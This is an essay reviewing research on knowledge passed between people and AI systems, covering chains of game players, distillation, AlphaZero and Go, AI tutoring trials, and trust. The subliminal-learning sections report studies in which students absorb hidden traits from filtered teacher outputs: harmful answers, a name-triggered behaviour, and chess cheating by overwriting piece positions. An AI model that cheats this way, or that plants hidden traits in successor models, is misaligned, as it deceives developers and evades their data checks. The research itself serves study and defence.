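The DeepMind agent's knowledge of a route lasts for one episode. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), 80 people in ten chains of eight passed on what they had learned to the next person in their chain. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with only two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player. Players could keep, edit or delete the message they had received. Part of their pay depended on how well the next player did.

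The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Later players also needed fewer key presses per level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and players who had done well made more changes to their messages. Some players failed at the first level of a game that their predecessor had beaten, but their chains often recovered immediately because the useful advice was still in the message.

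Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the chains and the solo players reached about the same level after about the same number of lives, so eight people with two lives each learned roughly as much as one person with sixteen. This comparison slightly understates what the chains achieved, since each new player had to start from the first level, while a solo player restarted from the last level reached.

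Chains of artificial learners can also preserve structure. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, each network trains on labels produced by the one before it, but doesn't have enough time to memorise them all. The regular part of the data tends to survive because a network needs fewer examples to learn it. This doesn't mean that what is passed on improves, and a useful exception to a rule could be lost because it takes more examples to learn. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose replacing their scripted bots with earlier generations of agents. They expect that skill would then build up, but leave this to future work.

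### Why copying alone doesn't raise average success

The learners in Goal Cycle did well because another agent was taking the penalties. If every agent waited for another to go first, none would learn the order. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a general form of this problem in 1988.

In his model, individuals either explore or copy. Explorers always find the right behaviour for the current environment, but exploring lowers their fitness. Copiers avoid this loss and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, the environment changes with probability u, making all the old behaviour wrong.

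If a share p of the population copies, the long-run chance q that a copier has the right behaviour satisfies

q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q].

The environment must have stayed the same, and the person copied must have been either an explorer or a copier who was right. Solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p).

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10, exploring costs 4, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten:

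| Share who copy | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's average payoff | Explorer's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 31% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

When copying is rare, copiers do better than explorers, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. The advantage disappears when five-sixths of the population copies. By then everyone earns an average of 6, the same as in a population made up only of explorers. The average is higher when half the population copies, but copiers still do better than explorers at that point, so copying continues to spread.

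The result changes if individuals copy first and explore only when the copied behaviour fails. If they can reliably tell when it fails, without losing any payoff by checking, everyone ends up with the right behaviour and exploration is needed in only one generation out of ten. The average payoff is then 10 − 0.1 × 4, or 9.6. The DeepMind agent that kept repeating a wrong route couldn't switch from copying to exploring in this way. The Goal Cycle learner that trained partly alone came closer, because it could explore when there was no expert to follow.

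Behaviour in Rogers's model is also either right or wrong, so it cannot improve gradually. Tessler's players could start from a partly correct message and add to it, a benefit of social learning that the model leaves out.

### Models that train other models

Language models often learn from other models by distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce another's outputs. Developers commonly use it to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one. Researchers call the two models "teacher" and "student", but the teacher's outputs need not be tailored to help the student learn.

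In the simplest version, the teacher model writes answers and the student trains on the text. This is behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator. In another version, the student also gets the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. If the teacher model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6 and "couch" 0.3, the text will contain only one of those words, but the student can learn that the other was a good choice too. Training then minimises

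L = −Σ_v p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

at each position, where the sum runs over the possible tokens v.

Developers usually filter the text before training, assuming that removing everything objectionable prevents the student from learning it. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that filtering can fail, and gave a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

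Researchers told a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings, it named owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training.

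Numbers from a model with no favourite animal produced no comparable change. Numbers from models that preferred other animals didn't make owls more popular either, so the effect depended on which animal the teacher model preferred.

More worrying behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They had this model generate numbers and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of harmless models. The researchers also had the harmful model write solutions to school mathematics problems and kept only the correct, innocent-looking ones. A student trained on these gave harmful answers to about 8 percent of the neutral questions.

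### Learning without a lesson

Subliminal learning is hard to fit into the idea of a demonstration. The student model learns from another agent's behaviour, so this is social learning, but a person who studied the teacher model's numbers for years would be unlikely to detect its preference for owls, even by reasoning about why it produced them.

Neither experiment required the model to intend to change a student. In one version of the owl experiment, the model was told to put its love of owls into its answers, which might look like an attempt to communicate, but the effect also appeared when the researchers trained the preference into the model without that instruction. The model trained on insecure code had no such instruction either.

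A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, which sets both the strength of its preference for owls (w) and one feature of the numbers it writes (3w). The teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its w to 1.2, so the feature of its numbers rises from 3 to 3.6. A student that learns to produce 3.6 must also raise its w to 1.2, which strengthens its own preference for owls. In a differently built model, where the preference for owls is −w, learning the same numbers would weaken that preference.

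Real models have billions of parameters, but Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for them. Suppose training moves the teacher model's parameters a small distance Δ from a starting point that it shares with the student. Its outputs on the student's training material then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

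Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So except in the special case where the overlap is zero, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever material it trains on. The theorem covers one small step from a shared starting point. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, or which traits a student will acquire.

In Cloud and colleagues' tests, traits generally didn't pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters. The general lack of transfer is also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the filters had missed references to owls, since a different model should have been able to understand those too.

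### How far the effect extends

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal works largely like a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. The student acquires a similar vector. When they cancelled the change along that vector's direction in a trained student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. When an animal's vector had no effect on the model's stated preferences, as with giraffes and frogs, the preference for that animal did not transfer to the student. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, which would explain why traits rarely passed between them.

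Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The transfer was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in only 13 percent with no introduction.

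In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer when they trained a whole model, so LoRA isn't essential. They also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. When students trained on numbers from a copy of their own model, 97 percent of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent of runs beat every control, typically by 0.8 points. A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but it made a very large difference in this setting. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

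Tang and colleagues also found that the signal isn't always well hidden. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred as often as they had in the originals. This kept between 40 and 92 percent of the effect in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 percent in another. Distillation from probabilities also gives the student the probability the teacher assigned to each animal's name, even when no animal appears in the text. Removing the animal names from the training calculation sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained between copies of the same model.

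A liking for owls is a simple trait that a user could produce just by asking for it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can pass between models in the same way. They trained a model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27 to 44 percent at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 27 percent. Restricting training to certain parts of the network raised the student's result to 60 percent. The best steering vector they found reached only 49 percent, so a single vector probably doesn't fully explain skills like this one.

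Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of this skill, but a student trained on the text alone learned only the format of the answers.

More troublingly, a student can also pick up behavior from its teacher that appears only under certain conditions. One teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A developer who didn't know what to look for could easily miss this behavior.

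*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for identifying and preventing such transfer without knowing the trait in advance. The method assumes that the teacher model shows the trait consistently across different tasks, so it may miss traits that appear only under certain conditions. The tests used only one language model.

### Shared records and written lessons

In the last experiment in *Beyond Owls*, the researchers steered a model acting as an agent so that it cheated in a chess game it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then had the model generate number sequences and trained students on them, using the model's probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model and at most 7 percent for students of models that the researchers hadn't steered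 towards cheating. An agent can therefore pass on a bad habit through records unrelated to the task where the habit shows.

Language-model agents can also share lessons in writing, as Tessler's players did. One agent saves a note about what worked, and another reads it in its prompt without any further training. Cloud and colleagues tried something similar by putting their number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training it on them. The model's favourite animal didn't change, so hidden traits of this kind seem to pass through training rather than reading.

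A written note can contain a mistake, and an agent that relies on the note may repeat the mistake, just as the DeepMind agent repeated a wrong route. But a person or another agent can find the mistake and delete it. About a fifth of the changes that Tessler's players made to their messages were deletions. Tessler and colleagues propose using their games to test whether AI systems can build up knowledge through language in the same way.

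This difference between reading and training matters less if a model is later trained on the notes. Developers already train models on earlier models' successful attempts at a task. Checking that an attempt succeeded doesn't show what else the next model might learn from it.

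## AI systems as teachers of people

A language model can pick up another model's traits by training on its outputs, but a person can't copy a machine's parameters. Programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, but someone can look up their moves for a long time without improving.

### From a machine's skill to a person's knowledge

To teach a person what an AI system has learned, someone first has to find something that the system uses and the person lacks. They then have to put it into a form the person can understand and choose examples that illustrate it. Finally, they have to test the person on new cases without the system, because the person may answer old cases from memory or simply rely on the system if it is available.

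*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. The overlap is large in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its neural network.

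Other parts of such networks are harder to match with human ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different grandmaster-level network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may still represent these concepts in a form that the method can't detect, but an explanation in familiar chess terms would probably leave out some of what makes the network strong.

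This gap in concepts is the main obstacle to learning something new from a machine. The machine's idea is hard to explain in words, because existing words stand for ideas that people already have. Schut and colleagues argue that people can learn a concept from examples before it has a name. Chess students already learn this way, by solving sets of puzzles on a single theme.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

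To test this, Schut and colleagues first had to find concepts to teach. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, and its network turns every position on the way into a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a vector v that gives a higher score to the continuation AlphaZero chose than to one it rejected, at every step t:

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻.

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the network's numbers for the positions that the chosen and rejected continuations reach after t steps. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way. Of all the vectors that fit, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set the irrelevant ones to zero. (A vector of zeros also fits the condition as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.)

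Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers, (4, 1, 7) for the chosen continuation and (4, 3, 2) for the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, 1) gives the chosen continuation a score of 7 and the rejected one a score of 2. Only the third number affects these scores, so it is a possible reason for the choice.

The search used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 percent against the other, so these positions probably involved ideas that AlphaZero learned late. Most of the resulting vectors were of no use for teaching, and the researchers applied two filters:

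1. **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero served as the student. It had to agree with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of a concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, and did the same with random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
2. **Novelty.** The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1 percent.

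About 17 in every 1,000 candidate concepts would pass both tests. A concept counts as novel if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a grandmaster might already know it but seldom have used it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They solved one set of puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

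| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, provoked Black into chasing it with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

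Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32 for those gains and losses. The improvement would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

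A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group. When the student was a neural network, the researchers checked whether random AlphaZero positions would have taught it as much. They didn't do this with the grandmasters, who may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. They also didn't test the players later to see whether they remembered what they had learned.

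The researchers did the teaching in this experiment, with software that selected positions by how well they fitted a vector. AlphaZero wasn't a teacher, because it changed nothing to help the players. Pedagogical sampling would have selected positions by what a grandmaster was likely to conclude from them, and might therefore have taught the players more. Letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero, which the researchers suggest for future work, might also have helped.

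### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from far more players, though without a controlled lesson. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured how far professionals' moves fell short of a superhuman program's:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move).

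V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If V would be 56 percent after the program's move and is 52 percent after the player's, the gap is 4 percentage points. Across 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points.

The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players could study only the moves it had made. It narrowed sharply after October 2017, when the release of the open-source program Leela Zero let them explore any position and see how the program would answer each possible move and what chance of winning it estimated. Players doing military service, who had no access to such programs, didn't improve. This is good evidence that the programs mattered, although those players presumably had less time for Go in general. *Computers and chess masters* cites another study, by Choi and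 colleagues, in which younger players improved much more than older ones.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its actions. But an open-source program also lets players memorise as many good moves as they like, in any position they choose. Almost all the improvement came in the first 50 moves, where positions recur most often and memorising is most useful. Players showed no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, where they made their largest mistakes.

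*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) extended the analysis to 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had recorded in such positions before. These new moves also became associated with better decisions, so players weren't just repeating established human openings more accurately. However, a player could have memorised a move from a program at home before it appeared in the tournament record.

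*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares four centuries of games and finds that the first two moves changed sharply in 2018. The rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. The new ideas were mostly variations within familiar types of opening, and no new families appeared.

Changes later in the game are harder to explain by memorisation, because middle-game positions rarely repeat. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of these dependencies open than their predecessors did, approaching the level of the Go program Leela Zero. But the increase began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and human error rates still rise as unresolved fights accumulate. Players may have learned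 from programs that such positions are worth entering, without learning to play them nearly as well as the programs do.

The Go studies therefore show that programs helped players improve, but not how much of the improvement came from understanding rather than memory. Schut and colleagues' test on unseen puzzles was better at ruling out memory, but it had only four players.

### Passing the lesson on

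If people have learned something from a machine, they should be able to teach it to others after the machine is gone. Two experiments tested this with games in which players move through a network and gain or lose points on each link. People tend to avoid an early loss even when it leads to larger gains later.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues arranged 177 people in chains of eight. Each player watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's moves and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half of the chains, a program that accepted early losses took the second position. The next person did better as a result, but the benefit soon disappeared further down the chain. People copied less faithfully when a solution involved a large loss, so the chains lost good solutions of this kind.

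Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, found a more lasting effect with 1,155 people. They set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach seven gains of 400, for a total of 2,650. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000.

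Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. It passed to people in all 15 mixed populations and lasted until the final generation in nine of them. Every player met new networks, so copying an old path wasn't enough. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players in each later generation described the strategy in writing, although nobody would pass these descriptions on. The mixed populations' average advantage over the all-human populations shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

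The later experiment gave people better conditions for learning. They could see the average scores of five players from the previous generation and choose one to learn from. Ninety percent of the first learners chose a machine. They then watched the chosen player on four networks, repeated the moves, tried for themselves and got feedback.

Numbers also protect a lesson. Suppose a person has a 70 percent chance of learning the strategy from someone who uses it. In a single chain, it reaches the sixth person after the machine with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. In a population where only one of eight players knows it, each newcomer has a 5/8 chance of being able to choose that player. If everyone who can does so, the probability that at least one of the eight newcomers learns the strategy is

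1 − (1 − 0.7 × 5/8)⁸ ≈ 99 percent.

Six of the real populations lost the strategy, so learning it was probably harder than this. The researchers' own simulation also suggests that choosing whom to copy is essential, since the machines' contribution didn't last when learners copied someone at random. The strategy also fits into one sentence, while AlphaZero's plans may be closer to the strategies that people couldn't pass on in pilot experiments, which required long, exact sequences of moves.

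### Better work with help, or better work afterwards

Most people who learn from an AI system want to learn something other people already know. A chatbot can explain fractions in ordinary words, so the gap in concepts matters much less. But it can also do the fractions for them, which is a problem when they are trying to learn.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes another, in which 452 programming students at TU Munich did a Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris, or without AI. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 153 students on a university course in mathematical proof got access to AI support either earlier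 or later in the term. In each trial, help from AI improved the work students did with it, but not their later test results (SD stands for standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary):

| Kind of help | Work done with AI available | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Programming, ChatGPT | Better | No gain (−0.01 SD) |
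| Programming, Iris | Better | No gain (−0.07 SD) |
| Proof course, earlier access | 2.56 points better | 2.47 points worse, not significant |

If the school students without AI had scored 50 in both practice and exam, those with GPT-4 would have scored 74 in practice and about 42 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was helping students learn. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave guidance designed with teachers instead of direct answers. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this version reduced the harm, but this does not show that students learned more than they would have without AI.

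Help can also make people give up sooner once it stops. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT for some problems were less persistent and did worse on later problems without it. In a version with fractions, participants were told they could ask ChatGPT for answers and that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right. Many students do homework under similar conditions, but someone with a strong reason to learn might use the same chatbot differently.

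Experienced people may lose skills too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of doctors at several colonoscopy centres. When working without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, other changes between them may have contributed to the drop.

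### Tutors that did help people learn

Some trials have found gains on unaided tests. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied a textbook for an exam, with a reward for doing well. Some also had an AI tutor, either from the start or only after reading on their own. Access from the start raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. When students had to read first, the gain was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

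This result goes against the idea that an AI tutor has to limit its help to be useful. The reward may partly explain the result, since these students gained nothing by having the tutor do their work.

AI tutors can also compare well with human teaching. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors prepared students for the GRE, an admission test for graduate study, after seeing which questions each student had got wrong on a first test. The two groups of students made equivalent gains, defined as a difference within a quarter of a standard deviation. In undergraduate physics, Kestin and colleagues found that a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. That tutor followed a planned lesson, so the result doesn't extend to an ordinary chatbot.

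*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils' usual revision for science exams in British schools. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the comparison group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 285 of the 929 pupils who took the first test didn't take the final one, and more of them were in the comparison group. This would have made Medly look less effective than it was if weaker pupils were more likely to drop out, and more effective than it was if stronger pupils were.

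An AI tutor also has to get students to use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy, in a two-year school experiment. Almost every student tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

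One remedy is to build the help into the exercise. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that structured support from an AI after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right. On a delayed test, the most encouraging results came when the AI was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise, but those gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to one exercise the students had practised.

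Another approach is to leave the practice to the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, far more than in the other trials. However, a short course in one conversational skill is hard to compare with a term of mathematics.

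People forget even a good lesson if they don't practise what it taught. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, had students attempt problems with an AI's help before being taught the material. The researchers then assigned some students to practise recalling the material at spaced intervals, on either a fixed or an adaptive schedule, and let the others study with AI however they liked. How much students retained over the next seven weeks depended on how this practice was organised.

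## Whether exchanging knowledge makes AI systems more trustworthy

A student who learns fractions from a chatbot has to take much of the lesson on trust, because anyone who could catch every mistake wouldn't need the lesson. Teaching might itself help, because people have more to judge a system by when it explains what it knows and they can correct it than when it only gives answers.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) distinguishes a user's trust from a system's trustworthiness. Trust is the user's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does when the outcome is uncertain, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability.

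A user can trust a chatbot the right amount overall and still trust the wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 answers out of 100 right, and a user accepts 80 of them at random. On average, she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. That makes 68 good decisions, fewer than the 80 she would have made by accepting everything. To do better, she has to be able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

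People also use systems they don't trust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking stupid. They doubted the accuracy of AI but relied on it anyway, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews can't show how common this is. But if convenience decides what people use, better evidence about a system may change their opinion of it without changing whether they use it.

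### The argument from teaching to trust

The case for exchange runs as follows:

1. Sound trust in a source needs evidence of its competence and its intentions.
2. Teaching and being taught produce such evidence, because each side shows what it believes and the other can correct it.
3. Machines that model what people know and want can teach and learn in this way.
4. So passing knowledge in both directions makes exchange between people and AI systems more trustworthy.

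Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call the ability to teach a key feature of cooperative intelligence because it spreads useful knowledge and so lets agents achieve more together. They expect that programs such as AlphaZero would be much more useful if people could learn directly from the programs' inner workings. These claims are about shared benefits rather than trustworthiness, and the paper discusses deception as a separate problem.

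Gweon and colleagues support the idea of machines taking part in such exchanges as a goal for research. Their example is a robot that starts vacuuming while someone is trying to nap. When the person tells it not to do that again, a socially intelligent robot would work out that the noise was the problem and finish the job once the person was awake. They also suggest that because this kind of learning is cooperative, it may reduce the risks of machines with strong social skills. They leave open whether language models reason about other minds at all.

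A machine can also teach without reasoning about what the learner believes. In the AlphaZero study, puzzles improved grandmasters' scores even though nobody had chosen them with a grandmaster's beliefs in mind. A machine that does model people can misinterpret their behaviour, as when Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot mistook ordinary behaviour for a lesson.

### How people judge a teacher

People seem to look for evidence of both competence and intent. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people depend so heavily on communication that they need mental mechanisms to guard against accidental and deliberate misinformation. Sperber and colleagues think honesty is a bigger problem than competence, because other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly, and they sometimes benefit from misleading us.

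Haritz and colleagues point out that human ideas of benevolence and integrity fit software poorly. But the company that builds an AI tutor has its own interests and decides what to train the tutor to achieve, so a user still has reason to ask what the tutor's lessons are for.

Children can be vigilant even when a teacher says nothing false. Gweon and Asaba (2018) describe a study in which six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet show a learner one function of a toy. The children rated the puppet lower if the toy had three other functions than if it had only the one. In another experiment, six-year-olds explored a toy more broadly if the teacher had previously left something out.

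Gweon and Asaba's *Order Matters* found that the 28 six- and seven-year-olds could tell a teacher who gave a complete lesson from one who gave an incomplete lesson, whichever they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds could do so only if they saw the complete lesson first, perhaps because they needed it for comparison.

Adults also take into account what the teacher knew. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, describe a model in which a teacher who knows the functions f chooses which ones, d, to demonstrate:

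P(d | f, α) ∝ exp(α U(d) − C(d)).

U(d) is the value of the demonstration to the learner, C(d) is the effort it takes, and α is how much weight the teacher gives to teaching well. An observer can use Bayes's rule to estimate α from the demonstration.

Suppose one function of a device is worth 3 to the learner and another is worth 1, and showing either takes 1 unit of effort. A teacher is equally likely to be indifferent (α = 0) or helpful (α = 1). The model then gives these results:

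| What the teacher knew | What the teacher showed | Probability that the teacher is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Both functions | Both | 86% |
| Both functions | Only the valuable one | 69% |
| Both functions | Only the minor one | 23% |
| Only the minor one | The minor one | 65% |

The last two teachers give the same lesson, but only one of them left out something better.

Bass and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 adults, who watched cartoons about a device with two useful functions and two trivial ones. Ratings rose with the number and value of the functions the teacher showed. Ratings for the same lesson were lower if the teacher knew more. The model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in average ratings across 15 conditions, after the researchers fitted two of its parameters to those averages. They excluded 462 people, mostly or entirely for wrong answers about what the teacher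 had discovered or taught, so the results may overstate how well people keep track of what a teacher knows and teaches.

These adults had seen all four functions before they judged the teacher, and the children also knew what the toy could do. A student with an AI tutor usually doesn't know what the tutor has left out. The experiments therefore show that people care about omissions they can recognize, which helps less when someone is learning a subject for the first time.

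People can also learn when to trust an AI from its record of right and wrong answers, without any teaching. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people saw an AI's answers along with its stated confidence. They began by assuming that it was right about 65 percent of the time when it reported 50 percent confidence. Over 50 rounds, they learned on average how accurate it was at each level of confidence, even when it consistently overstated or understated its confidence, though some individuals didn't learn. This works when people soon find out whether an answer was right, but someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may not find out for thirty years.

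### A trial with radiologists

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether well-chosen examples help doctors decide when to trust an AI that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student.

The researchers chose the examples by Bayesian Teaching, a version of pedagogical sampling:

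P_teacher(D | Θ) ∝ P_learner(Θ | D) × P(D).

Here Θ is the AI's diagnosis of one X-ray, and D is a set of example X-rays. P(D) restricts the choice to sets of four: a pneumothorax that the AI found, one it missed, a healthy lung it recognised and a false alarm. For each X-ray, a computer drew 10,000 such sets and picked one that would almost certainly lead a simulated learner to the AI's diagnosis. The simulated learner was a version of the AI that had set its decision thresholds from just the four examples, not a model of a radiologist.

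Participants worked through three blocks of eight X-rays, and the AI misdiagnosed half of each block. In the first block, participants made their own diagnosis, studied the examples, saw a heat map of where the AI had detected signs of pneumothorax, and then predicted the AI's diagnosis. In the other two blocks, they saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. One of these blocks included both examples and heat maps, and the other included only heat maps.

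On average, participants predicted the AI's diagnosis correctly for six out of eight X-rays. A perfect diagnostician who assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted four correctly. But the heat map showed the AI's computed probability of pneumothorax for each part of the image, which revealed much of the answer.

The certification results, over both blocks, were:

| | Certified | Not certified |
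|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 46 | 18 |
| AI was wrong | 25 | 39 |

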